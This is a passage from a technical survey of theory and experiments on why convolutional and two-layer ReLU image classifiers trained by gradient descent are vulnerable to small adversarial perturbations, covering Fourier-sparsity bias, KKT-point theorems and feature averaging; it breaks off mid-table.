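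Faghri and colleagues also used the norm to attack real image classifiers. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes its Fourier transform, sets every coefficient to magnitude ε while keeping its phase, and transforms the result back. They ran 20 steps against about two dozen CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. One had standard training, and the rest had adversarial training or training against corruptions such as noise and blur. For each network, they searched for the largest ε, in increments of 0.5/255 up to 8/255, that lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

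Networks trained only against corruptions did about as well on this measure as adversarially trained ones. At ε = 20/255, every network's accuracy was close to zero, but this ε allows unusually large perturbations. When every coefficient has magnitude 20/255, the root-mean-square change per pixel is also 20/255, while the usual sup-norm attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel by at most 8/255.

The attack can also target a chosen band of frequencies. In an illustration on the standard network, a high-frequency attack succeeded with a budget of 8/255, but a low-frequency attack needed 50/255. The theorem cannot explain this asymmetry, because its penalty treats all frequencies alike. The experiment also did not compare convolutional networks with other architectures, so it cannot show that convolution causes the asymmetry.

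### What small kernels change

Practical networks use filters only a few pixels wide. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out the penalty for two-layer linear networks with a filter of width $K$. The penalty is the l1 norm of the Fourier coefficients when the filter is full width, but at $K = 1$ it is the Euclidean norm, which does not favor Fourier sparsity. For single-channel inputs, adding more filters in parallel does not change the penalty at any width.

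At $K = 2$, the penalty is a constant times the square root of

$$\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\ \sum_k \frac{|\hat w[k]|^2}{1 + \alpha\cos(2\pi k/D)}.$$

The minimisation penalises low frequencies less than high ones when α is positive, and does the reverse when α is negative. In the two-point case, the minimising α is near +1 if neighbouring pixels of $x$ tend to have the same sign and near −1 if they tend to have opposite signs. The classifier is then a copy of $x$ with its high frequencies damped if α is near +1, or its low frequencies damped if α is near −1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, so on this simple dataset a small kernel should push the classifier towards *low* frequencies.

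Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that shrinking the filters pushes the classifier's weights towards high frequencies, and that its adversarial perturbations shift the same way. Their argument rests on the uncertainty principle, which implies that a filter confined to few pixels cannot also be confined to few frequencies.

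The first step is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. The principle forces a narrow filter to spread over many frequencies, but it does not favour the high ones. For instance, a filter of three equal weights passes the lowest frequency three times as strongly as the highest. The proof also covers only the convolutional layers, but the final layer can strengthen or weaken any frequency.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: fully connected, full-width convolutional, small-kernel convolutional and *locally connected*. A locally connected network uses small windows, as a small-kernel one does, but has separate weights for each position. To find out which frequencies each kind can use, they hid a faint class-specific pattern in one frequency band of all training and test images. If a network's accuracy rises well above its level without the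 pattern, the network has learned the pattern. The table gives the results for linear networks, for which that level is mostly about 41%.

| Linear network | l1 norm of the weights' Fourier coefficients, one hidden layer | Accuracy with high-frequency pattern, one hidden layer | Same, three hidden layers | Attack success, sup norm 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2,232 | 41.4% | 41.2% | 100% |
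| Full-width convolutional | 1,598 | 41.4% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Small-kernel convolutional | 2,623 | 53.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Locally connected | not given | 46.2% | 54.7% | 100% |

The full-width network has the smallest Fourier norm, as the theorem predicts, and its norm falls to 1,418 with three hidden layers. The small-kernel network has a larger norm than even the fully connected network, so the theorem is a poor guide to the networks people use. All four kinds of network could use a low-frequency pattern almost perfectly, but only the deep small-kernel network made full use of the high-frequency one. Sharing weights across positions seems to matter mainly in deep networks. With one hidden layer, the locally connected network had a usual accuracy of 35%, so the pattern helped it nearly as much as it helped the small-kernel network.

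Ortega Caro and colleagues also varied the kernel width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale images. Smaller kernels led to learned weights with a larger share of their energy at high frequencies, and adding layers widened the gap. The perturbations that fooled small-kernel networks also contained more high-frequency energy. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but not on MNIST, which they attributed to the lack of useful high-frequency information in handwritten digits. The data might also explain the conflict with the two-point calculation, because in a large dataset the classifier depends on the differences between the hardest examples, and these differences may have much more high-frequency content than the photographs.

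The last column, which matters most for robustness, shows that the attack succeeded on essentially every image for every architecture. Kernel size affected which perturbations worked, but there is no sign that it affected whether any worked. The results also can't reveal differences in robust radius, because the perturbation budget was large enough to defeat every architecture. Finding those differences would require measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each architecture at matched accuracy.

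### Networks with activation functions

Gunasekar and colleagues expected networks with nonlinear activations, pooling and many parallel filters to show some related preference for sparse spectra, though they did not expect the exact result to hold. Experiments by Ortega Caro and colleagues partly support this. They hid a pattern in a random tenth of the Fourier coefficients and trained ReLU versions of their networks. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 54.9% for the fully connected network, from 52.4% to 87.2% for the full-width convolutional network and from 56.7% to 97.8% for the small-kernel one. Convolutional networks thus remain much better at using a few informative frequencies. The perturbations that fooled the full-width ReLU network also had sparser spectra than those for the fully connected one, but those for the small-kernel network were the least sparse of the three.

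They then compared a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, with vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and contain little convolution. They stopped training the ResNet early so that all the models had about 80% test accuracy. The perturbations for the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies. Early stopping probably understated the difference, because perturbations for a ResNet18 move to higher frequencies as training proceeds. The attack still fooled the transformers on at least 99.7% of images.

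Theory for nonlinear convolutional networks is less complete. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) finds that linear networks use only the dominant frequencies of each main pattern in the data. Deep nonlinear networks also learn these patterns in stages, but they seem to learn structure that the linear theory does not capture. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) describes nonlinear networks whose inner representation uses only a few frequencies. Neither result gives a robust radius.

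Recent measurements suggest that high frequencies are only part of the problem. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) applies a low-pass filter to clean and attacked images and reports that the accuracy gap between them grows as the filter lets more frequencies through. This is weak evidence for a special role of high frequencies, since a wider filter also lets through more of any perturbation. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests the role of frequency more directly in vision-language models. With a sup-norm budget of 8/255 on 400 samples, attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time and attacks restricted to high frequencies 82%, so blocking one band would leave these models almost as exposed as before.

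The stopping time may also matter. Moon and colleagues studied sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at weights shifted slightly to increase the loss. On two-layer diagonal networks, its Euclidean version has the same limit as gradient descent, but the network relies first on the weak coordinates of the data and later on the strong ones. Since these coordinates correspond to frequencies in a linear convolutional network, such a network could likewise have the predicted limit but still depend on quite different frequencies when training ends.

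The rival account mentioned earlier, that networks are vulnerable even before training, also applies to convolutional networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights typically have adversarial perturbations of Euclidean length around $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for inputs with $d$ values, and that a single gradient step can find them. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 2% of the image's length, up to a constant factor. Gradient descent's preference for sparse spectra cannot cause this vulnerability, because these networks are untrained. For trained networks, the theorems in this section show that the preference can reduce robustness in the usual norms, but they cover only networks with no activation functions and with filters as wide as the image.

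## Theorems that two-layer ReLU networks converge to non-robust solutions

A two-layer ReLU network can be far more robust than any linear classifier, but on some datasets gradient training provably does not find a robust one. The proof combines a general theorem about which networks training can converge to with a calculation showing that, on these datasets, all of those networks are easy to fool.

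### Where training ends

Let $N_\theta(x)$ be the output of a homogeneous network with weights θ, and let $y_i = \pm 1$ be the label of the training input $x_i$. Lyu and Li study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential or logistic loss. They assume that at some moment the total loss is below a threshold (1 for the exponential loss, $\ln 2$ for the logistic) that guarantees correct labels on all training examples. From then on, the loss falls to zero and the weights grow without limit. Any direction that the weights approach again and again is the direction of a KKT point of

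$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

This problem is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every example a signed output of at least 1. Solving it is equivalent to maximising the parameter margin γ, because a network whose smallest signed output is 1 has weights of length $\gamma^{-1/L}$.

A weight vector is a KKT point if it satisfies the constraints and there are numbers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

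$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta N_\theta(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ y_i N_\theta(x_i) > 1.$$

The weights are therefore a combination of the network's gradients at the examples with the smallest signed output, which serve as support vectors. A ReLU unit has no derivative when its input is zero, so the conditions allow any slope between 0 and 1 there.

Lyu and Li's proof separates growth in the weight vector's norm from changes in its direction. They track a smoothed parameter margin, $\log(1/\text{loss})/\|\theta\|^L$, which never decreases after the loss falls below the threshold and increases whenever the direction changes. Since this margin is bounded above, the direction cannot keep changing at a fixed rate as the weights grow, so there must be times when the weight vector grows with almost no change in direction. With the exponential loss, the weights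 move along the sum of $e^{-u_i}\, y_i \nabla_\theta N_\theta(x_i)$, where $u_i$ is the signed output on example $i$. If this sum points along $\theta$, the KKT equation holds with $\lambda_i$ proportional to $e^{-u_i}$. As the weights grow, examples with larger signed outputs contribute a shrinking share of the sum.

This leaves open whether the weights settle on one direction. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever under gradient flow. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction does converge for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers, because its path has finite length.

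With hidden layers, a KKT point may not be even a local optimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the largest parameter margin. For ReLU networks, it also covers only gradient flow, because Lyu and Li's proof for finite step sizes requires a smooth network. *Flavors of Margin* proves a version for steepest descent in any norm, with that norm replacing the Euclidean one in the problem above. The rest of this section concerns the Euclidean version and Euclidean perturbations.

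### A robust network for nearly orthogonal data

Vardi and colleagues apply the theorem to two-layer networks,

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where σ is the ReLU function and training adjusts all the $w_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$. Biases in the hidden layer do no harm to homogeneity here, because scaling all the weights by $c$ still multiplies the output by $c^2$.

The training set has $m$ inputs of Euclidean length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1. Let $p$ be the largest $|x_i \cdot x_j|$ over pairs of different inputs. If $p$ is much smaller than $d$, the inputs are nearly orthogonal and about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. No classifier can then have a robust radius much above $\sqrt{d/2}$ at both of two inputs with different labels, so the best possible radius is proportional to $\sqrt d$.

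Some two-layer network achieves this whenever $p \le a d$ for a constant $a$ below 1. It has one hidden neuron per example, with

$$w_j = \frac{2x_j}{d(1-a)}, \qquad b_j = -\frac{1+a}{1-a}, \qquad v_j = y_j .$$

Each neuron's input is 1 on its own example and at most −1 on every other. Perturbing an example by a vector of length $(1-a)\sqrt d/4$ changes each neuron's input by at most ½, so the example's own neuron stays on, the rest stay off, and the decision does not change. Random points on the sphere satisfy the condition with $a = ½$ with high probability, even if their number grows as a fixed power of $d$.

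### The theorem

Suppose that each class makes up at least a share $s$ of the examples and that

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

Vardi and colleagues prove that for every KKT point there is a vector

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \eta > 0, \qquad \|z\| \le \frac{C}{s}\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

with $C$ a constant, that fools the network on the whole training set. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example takes the output from 1 to −1 or below, and adding it to any negative example takes the output from −1 to 1 or above.

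The gap between this length and the attainable radius depends on the number of examples. If $p$ stays bounded and $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, $z$ has bounded length while the attainable radius grows as $\sqrt d$. For random points, $p$ is around $\sqrt d$ times a logarithm, so the theorem covers only about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. The length of $z$ is then about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithms.

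The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, provided gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. It covers only the training inputs. Vardi and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve on these than on new inputs, so failure on them is the stronger finding.

### A worked example

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ exactly orthogonal inputs, $x_i = \sqrt d\, e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Half the labels are +1 and half are −1. They compare two networks, each with one neuron per example and an output equal to the label on each of these inputs.

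| | Robust network | Bias-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights $w_j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias $b_j$ | −1 | 0 |
| Output weight $v_j$ | $y_j$ | $y_j$ |
| Squared length of all weights | $2d + 4$ | $d + 1$ |
| The same for $d$ = 10,000 | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Perturbation size | withstands any below $\sqrt d/2$ | output reverses at $2\sqrt2$ |
| The same for $d$ = 10,000 | 50 | 2.83 |

In the robust network, a perturbation must have length at least $\sqrt d/2$ to turn any other neuron on or the example's own neuron off. In the bias-free network, every other neuron receives an input of exactly 0, so even a tiny perturbation in the right direction turns it on. When $d$ is 10,000, a positive example has a single nonzero coordinate, with value 100. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples makes each of their neurons contribute −0.0004, and together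 they take the output from 1 to −1. Half that perturbation, with length 1.41, is enough to bring the output to 0.

The table understates the difference in parameter margin. Dividing a neuron's output weight by a positive number and multiplying its hidden weights and bias by the same number leaves the function unchanged but can shorten the weight vector. For $d$ = 10,000, the best rescaling reduces the squared length to 200 for the fragile, bias-free network and barely changes it for the robust one. The fragile network therefore has about 100 times the parameter margin of the robust one.

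The bias-free network is an illustration, not an endpoint of training, because its biases violate the KKT equation. The example also has three times as many inputs as the theorem allows. The KKT equation does explain why training cannot end at the robust network. It requires

$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the slope of neuron $j$ at example $i$, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The same coefficients appear in the weights and the bias. If a neuron responds only to its own example and pushes the output towards the correct label, both sums have a single term, with a coefficient that cannot be negative. Its bias therefore cannot be negative either. But the robust network needs a negative bias to keep each neuron off for all the other examples.

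### The proof in three steps

The proof uses these two equations directly. To simplify it, we assume every $v_j$ is +1 or −1 and consider the attack on a positive example $x_i$. We call a neuron positive or negative according to the sign of $v_j$.

1. Every training example has a signed output of exactly 1. Suppose one had more. Its $\lambda$ would be zero, so its input would not appear in any neuron's weights, and its output would come entirely from small overlaps with other examples, each at most $p+1$. To exceed 1 this way, some other example would need a total coefficient above $3/(d+1)$ across the neurons of one sign. But an example overlaps with itself by $d+1$, so such a large coefficient would push that example's own signed output above 1. Its $\lambda$ would then be zero too, which contradicts the large coefficient.

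2. Subtracting $z$ does not raise the input to any positive neuron. The weights of a positive neuron contain positive examples with plus signs and negative examples with minus signs, as the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ does. Each term in the weights overlaps with its counterpart in the sum by $d$ and with the other terms by at most $mp$ in total. The bound on $m$ keeps $mp$ well below $d$, so moving against the sum can only lower the neuron's input.

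3. Subtracting $z$ raises the combined output of the negative neurons by at least 2, which takes the network's output from 1 to −1 or below. These neurons may be off at $x_i$, in which case a small push would have no effect. The KKT equations limit how far below zero their inputs can be, however, and the first part of the perturbation brings them all to zero or above. From there on, each bit of movement lowers the network's output. The rate cannot be small, because the same neurons have to produce an output of −1 on every negative example.

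The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ has length about $\sqrt{md}$, and the multiple η needed is of order $1/m$ when the classes are balanced, so $z$ has length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. A shorter perturbation is enough when there are more examples, because a single direction then acts on more components of the weights at once.

### Experiments beyond the sample limit

With 10,000 dimensions, the limit on $m$ allows 3,333 exactly orthogonal inputs but only about a dozen random ones. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained two-layer networks on larger random datasets. They drew inputs uniformly from the sphere in 100 to 1,000 dimensions and assigned labels at random, using $d^{0.5}$, $d^{0.8}$, $d$, $d^{1.2}$ or $d^{1.5}$ examples. The largest dataset had over 31,000 examples.

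Training used the exponential loss and batches of 5,000. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and rose by 10% every 100 iterations, because the gradients would otherwise vanish long before the weights came near a KKT point. Training stopped at a loss of $10^{-30}$. Vardi and colleagues counted an example as on the margin if its signed output was within 10% of the smallest. They then moved all these examples along the theorem's direction and recorded the distance at which every one had changed label.

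This distance was far below $\sqrt d$ for every dataset size, and the results varied little over five random seeds. At $d^{0.5}$ examples, every example was on the margin, as the proof requires. At the larger sizes, at least 92% were, so one small perturbation changed the predicted label of almost every example. When the number of examples equalled the dimension, varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

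The experiments suggest that the bound on $m$ comes from the proof technique, as Vardi and colleagues conjecture. It is less clear whether a robust alternative was available, because the explicit robust network needs one neuron per example and most of the experiments used 1,000 neurons, too few for the larger datasets. The widest networks in the width comparison had enough neurons, but they were no more robust. The labels were also random, so the networks were memorising them and had no pattern to generalise to new inputs.

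Another version of the theorem covers datasets of any size, including ones with clusters. It applies the bound on $m$ and the other conditions only to the examples on the margin and guarantees the perturbation only for those, but nobody knows before training which examples will be on the margin.

### Clustered data and new inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed two of these restrictions in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their theorem covers new inputs as well as training inputs, and it allows the training set to be much larger than the dimension.

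The data come from $k$ clusters, each with a fixed label. Each input is the mean of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, at most 1, in each coordinate. The means $\mu_q$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. At σ = 1 the noise is about as long as the mean, so the clusters need not be tight. The training set needs at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability. Its size also has an upper limit, but that limit grows faster than any power of $d$.

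With high probability over the training set, three things are true:

- Every KKT point labels new inputs correctly, with an error rate that shrinks rapidly as $d$ grows. This holds for any width, so even a network with far more weights than examples does not overfit harmfully.
- There is a two-layer network with $k$ neurons that also labels almost all new inputs correctly and withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/8$. Each neuron detects one cluster, with weights $4\mu_q/d$ and a bias of −2.
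- At every KKT point, one perturbation of length at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, used with a plus or minus sign, changes the decision on almost all new inputs, provided each label covers a fixed share of the clusters.

If the means are random and $k$ is about $\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors, the perturbation is again of size around $d^{1/4}$, while robustness to perturbations of size $\sqrt d$ is attainable. With only a few clusters, there is no meaningful gap between the two sizes.

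A linear classifier with weights $w = \frac1d\sum_q y_q \mu_q$, where $y_q$ is the label of cluster $q$, helps explain the result. At the mean of cluster $q$, its output is about $y_q$, because the other clusters contribute almost nothing. The length of $w$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the distance to the boundary is only about $\sqrt{d/k}$. The classifier responds to all $k$ cluster directions at every input, whereas the robust network responds only to the direction of the input's own cluster. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network, although nonlinear, is sensitive to all $k$ directions in much the same way.

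If the clusters shrink to single points with exactly orthogonal means, this $w$ is the separator with the largest Euclidean margin. For $d$ = 10,000 and $k$ = 100, its robust radius is 10. No linear classifier can do better, but a nonlinear one can reach about 71. The theorem therefore implies that a network trained by gradient flow gains little of the extra robustness that its hidden layer could provide.

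The same property makes the network both accurate and fragile. Frei and colleagues show that at a KKT point, the positive neurons together have components of similar size along all the positive clusters, and the negative neurons along all the negative ones. The network therefore responds strongly, and with the right sign, to a new input from any cluster. An attacker can exploit the same components by moving an input slightly along every cluster direction at once. The theorem does not determine how these components are divided among individual neurons. That question concerns the training path and feature averaging, the tendency of each neuron to learn a mean of several class features.

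### The nearest-neighbour comparison

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Frei and colleagues compare it with the trained network when σ is $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the points in each cluster within a bounded distance of the cluster's mean. Both methods label new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to change the network's prediction, while changing the nearest-neighbour prediction takes a perturbation proportional to $\sqrt d$.

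Nearest neighbour keeps its advantage even when the clusters are not tight. At σ = 1, two inputs from the same cluster are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, and two from different clusters are about $2\sqrt d$ apart. An input must be perturbed by at least about $\sqrt d/2$ to become closer to an example from another cluster than to one from its own.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* showed that a robust classifier can exist even when the training data do not contain enough information to learn it. In this setting, the data do contain enough, because a very simple method learns a robust classifier from the same examples. The fragility on this data must therefore come from the combination of the network, the loss and gradient training.

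### One perturbation for all inputs and networks

In experiments, a single perturbation can change a network's decision on many different inputs, and a perturbation made for one network can also change the decisions of others. In these theorems, both effects follow from the form of $z$.

The direction of $z$ in Vardi and colleagues' theorem is $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which depends only on the training data. When the classes are the same size, it points from the average negative example to the average positive one. The attacker uses the same $z$ for every input, subtracting it from positive examples and adding it to negative ones. The second and third steps of the proof explain why this works: moving along $z$ from any input changes the inputs to the neurons in the same way, which helps the attack.

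The KKT equations also hold for every network that gradient flow can converge to on that dataset, so networks with different widths or starting weights share the vulnerability. An attacker who knows the training data can find the direction without access to any network.

In the clustered setting, the adversarial direction is $\sum_q y_q\mu_q$, which depends on the distribution and not on the sample. Two networks trained on separate samples are therefore vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction, which matches the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed between such networks. But width is the only architectural difference the theorems cover, so they cannot explain transfer between, for example, a shallow network and a deep one.

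### Correlated data

Both theorems assume that the inputs, or the cluster means, are nearly orthogonal. Raw photographs fit this assumption poorly, because their pixel values are never negative, so any two have a sizeable positive inner product unless one first subtracts an average image.

Frei and colleagues allow stronger correlation when there are fewer clusters, but the guarantee then weakens. With only a few clusters, the inner products can be a small fixed fraction of $d$, though this fraction is below a twentieth even for two clusters. In both theorems, the number of examples $m$ or clusters $k$ can be at most of order $d/p$, where $p$ is now the largest overlap between inputs or between means. The guaranteed perturbation has length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ or $\sqrt{d/k}$, so it cannot fall below order $\sqrt p$. If $p$ is a fixed fraction of $d$, this lower limit is proportional to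 $\sqrt d$, and the theorems no longer separate the trained network from the robust one.

The conditions are also hard to meet at realistic dimensions. Frei and colleagues require

$$k\left(p + 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1\right) \le \tfrac{1}{10}\left(d - 4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d + 1\right).$$

With σ = 1 and exactly orthogonal means, the condition requires about 1.4 million dimensions even for two clusters. With σ = 0.01 and 10,000 dimensions, it allows 26 clusters. The effect may well appear at much smaller sizes, as it did in Vardi and colleagues' experiments, but the proof doesn't guarantee it there.

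The same condition makes the data linearly separable. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds with many more clusters, when no linear classifier can fit the data. The earlier experiments offer some support. With random labels and $d^{1.5}$ examples, a linear classifier almost certainly could not fit the data, and a single perturbation still changed nearly every predicted label.

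### Deeper networks

The convergence theorem applies to homogeneous networks of any depth, but the non-robustness proofs apply only to two-layer networks. Both papers leave open whether the non-robustness results extend to deeper networks.

The formula for the hidden weights suggests why the result is difficult to extend to deeper networks. In a two-layer network, a neuron's effect on the output always has the sign of $v_j$. Its weights therefore combine all positive examples with one sign and all negative examples with the other, which lets $z$ push every neuron in the harmful direction. In a deeper network, a first-layer neuron might raise the output on one input and lower it on another, depending on which later neurons are on. Its weights are still a combination of training inputs, but the signs are no longer determined by the labels.

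The theorems also assume that the network is homogeneous. Bias terms after the first hidden layer break homogeneity, and so do skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and are standard in deep image networks. Frei and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Kunin and co-authors that extends the bias towards large parameter margins to a wider family called quasi-homogeneous networks. That result does not by itself show that those networks are fragile.

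### Do practical networks come near a KKT point?

The theorems describe a limit that training approaches very slowly. For a two-layer network, Lyu and Li prove that the norm of the weight vector grows only as the square root of $\log t$, where $t$ is training time. They also trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, and sped this up by raising the learning rate as the loss fell.

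| Epoch | Training loss | Parameter margin, share of final value | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 5% | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 11% | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 39% | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 100% | 99.1% |

At a loss of $10^{-10}$, which is very low for ordinary training, the parameter margin was a twentieth of its later value. Networks used in practice are probably far from the limit by this measure.

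Lyu and Li observed the gains in Euclidean robustness in this network. Robust accuracy on the training images improved steadily up to epoch 935. It then kept improving until epoch 10,000 for perturbations below about 0.3, but hardly changed for some larger ones. The theorems compare the endpoint with a more robust network, not with the same network at an earlier stage. These results are evidence against reading the theorems as a claim that networks become more fragile as they approach a KKT point.

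There is some evidence that practical networks stabilise during training. Ji and Telgarsky plotted the normalised signed output for every CIFAR-10 example as training progressed. These values converged for a homogeneous version of AlexNet, which the theory covers, and for a DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections and which the theory does not cover. This stability is necessary for convergence to a KKT point but does not establish it.

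Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, provide evidence about the KKT equation itself by using it for membership inference, which means working out which examples a network trained on. They take a pool of candidate images, compute the gradient of the margin for each, and search for the coefficients $\lambda_i$ that best reproduce the network's weights as a combination of those gradients. If the KKT equation holds approximately, training images near the margin should get large coefficients and images outside the training set small ones. They report that this works better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 when the attacker knows only the weights and the candidate pool, and that it also works on architectures that are not homogeneous.

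They build on work by Haim and co-authors, who in 2022 used the same equation to reconstruct dozens of training images almost exactly from a network's weights. Such reconstructions have worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple networks.

These successes suggest that the KKT equation has some bearing on practical networks, but they are only indirect evidence that the networks are close to satisfying it. Gradient descent builds up a network's weights by adding gradients at the training examples, so the weights should contain information about those examples long before convergence. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights, leads to the same equation through a different mechanism. Training images could therefore be recoverable from a network that is still too far from a KKT point for the non-robustness theorems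 to apply.

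## Analyses of the training path in two-layer networks

The KKT theorems describe a limit that practical training may never come near, and they do not show which features individual neurons learn. Following the weights step by step from their random starting values gives results for finite training times and shows what each neuron learns, at least on clustered data, but it requires stricter assumptions about those starting values. It also clarifies which parts of the setup make the network fragile. With different labels or a different activation function, gradient training on the same inputs can find a network that is nearly as robust as possible.

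### How neurons come to learn averages

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows gradient descent on almost the same clustered data that Frei and colleagues studied. The $k$ centres $\mu_q$, of length $\sqrt d$ and with labels $y_q$, are now exactly orthogonal, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The network has $m$ positive neurons with output weight $1/m$ and $m$ negative neurons with output weight $-1/m$. Gradient descent on the logistic loss adjusts only the hidden weights and biases.

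At every step, the hidden weights of a neuron are its starting weights plus a combination of cluster centres, $\sum_q (\lambda_q/d)\,\mu_q$, plus a combination of the noise vectors in the training examples. The coefficient $\lambda_q$ is roughly the neuron's response to centre $q$. For a positive neuron, each step changes it by

$$\frac{\eta d}{nm}\; y_q \sum_{i} \frac{1}{1+e^{u_i}},$$

where η is the step size, $n$ the number of examples and $u_i$ the signed output on example $i$. The sum runs over the examples in cluster $q$ for which the neuron is on.

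Small starting weights make the network's output almost zero everywhere, so every example begins with the same factor, about ½. They also let the first step outweigh each neuron's random starting weights. Because the noise is about as long as the centres, a neuron is initially on for some examples in every cluster. The first step therefore adds a little of every positive centre to each positive neuron and subtracts a little of every negative centre. Li and colleagues prove that each neuron is then on for all training examples of its own class, and stays on for them throughout the period they analyse.

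From then on, all positive neurons receive nearly the same update. The coefficients of the positive centres also stay close to one another, because a cluster with smaller signed outputs has a larger factor $1/(1+e^{u_i})$, which makes its coefficient grow faster. They all grow roughly like $\ln(\eta t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The coefficients of the negative centres stay close to zero, because negative examples stop affecting a positive neuron once the neuron is off for them. Each positive neuron thus ends up pointing towards the mean of the positive centres, and each negative neuron towards the mean of the negative centres, which is called feature averaging.

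The theorem holds from about $1/\eta$ steps up to a number of steps that is exponential in roughly $\sqrt k$. Throughout this period, the network labels almost all new inputs correctly, but the perturbation

$$-\frac{2(1+c)}{k}\Big(\sum_{\text{positive}}\mu_q-\sum_{\text{negative}}\mu_q\Big)$$

or its negative changes the decision on almost all of them. Here $c$ bounds the ratio of the two classes' cluster counts. With equal counts, the perturbation has length $4\sqrt{d/k}$. By their calculation, the robust network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/3$.

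These constants are loose, since $4\sqrt{d/k}$ is below $\sqrt d/3$ only when there are more than 144 clusters. The dimension must also be at least of order $k^{10}$, which would be ten billion for 10 clusters if the unstated constant were 1. Within these limits, the theorem confirms a conjecture from *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) that a ReLU network trained from small starting weights approaches the averaged classifier.

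### A worked case with 20 clusters

The cost of averaging is easy to calculate exactly at the cluster centres. Rescale the inputs so that the centres have length 1, and take 12 positive and 8 negative clusters. Let $S_+$ be the sum of the positive centres and $S_-$ the sum of the negative ones. The averaged classifier is

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot S_+)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot S_-).$$

At a positive centre, the first neuron's input is 1 and the second's is 0, so the output is 1. Suppose an attacker lowers the component of $x$ along each of the 12 positive centres by 0.05 and raises it along each of the 8 negative centres by 0.05. The first neuron's input falls by 0.6 to 0.4 and the second's rises to 0.4, so the output is zero. The perturbation has length $\sqrt{20\times 0.05^2}=1/\sqrt{20}=0.22$, and any further movement in the same direction flips the decision. No shorter perturbation can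 bring the output to zero, because the difference between the two neurons' inputs changes by at most $\sqrt{20}$ per unit of distance. The same calculation gives 0.22 at the negative centres.

The perturbed input still has a component of 0.95 along its own centre and at most 0.05 along any other, so a nearest-centre classifier would still classify it correctly. The linear classifier with weights $S_+-S_-$ has the same radius of 0.22 at every centre.

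The limit on any classifier's robustness is again half the distance between two centres, here $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that this limit holds even when the inputs are noisy. Take an input from a positive cluster and an input with the same noise from a negative cluster. Perturbations of length $\sqrt2/2$ can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier can give only one label. Counting over all pairs of opposite clusters, they find that perturbations of this size cause errors on at least 8 inputs in 20, which is the error rate of a classifier that labels everything positive.

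Giving each cluster its own neuron is not enough to reach this limit. The table compares three classifiers on the 20 clusters.

| Classifier | Radius at positive centres | Radius at negative centres |
|---|---|---|
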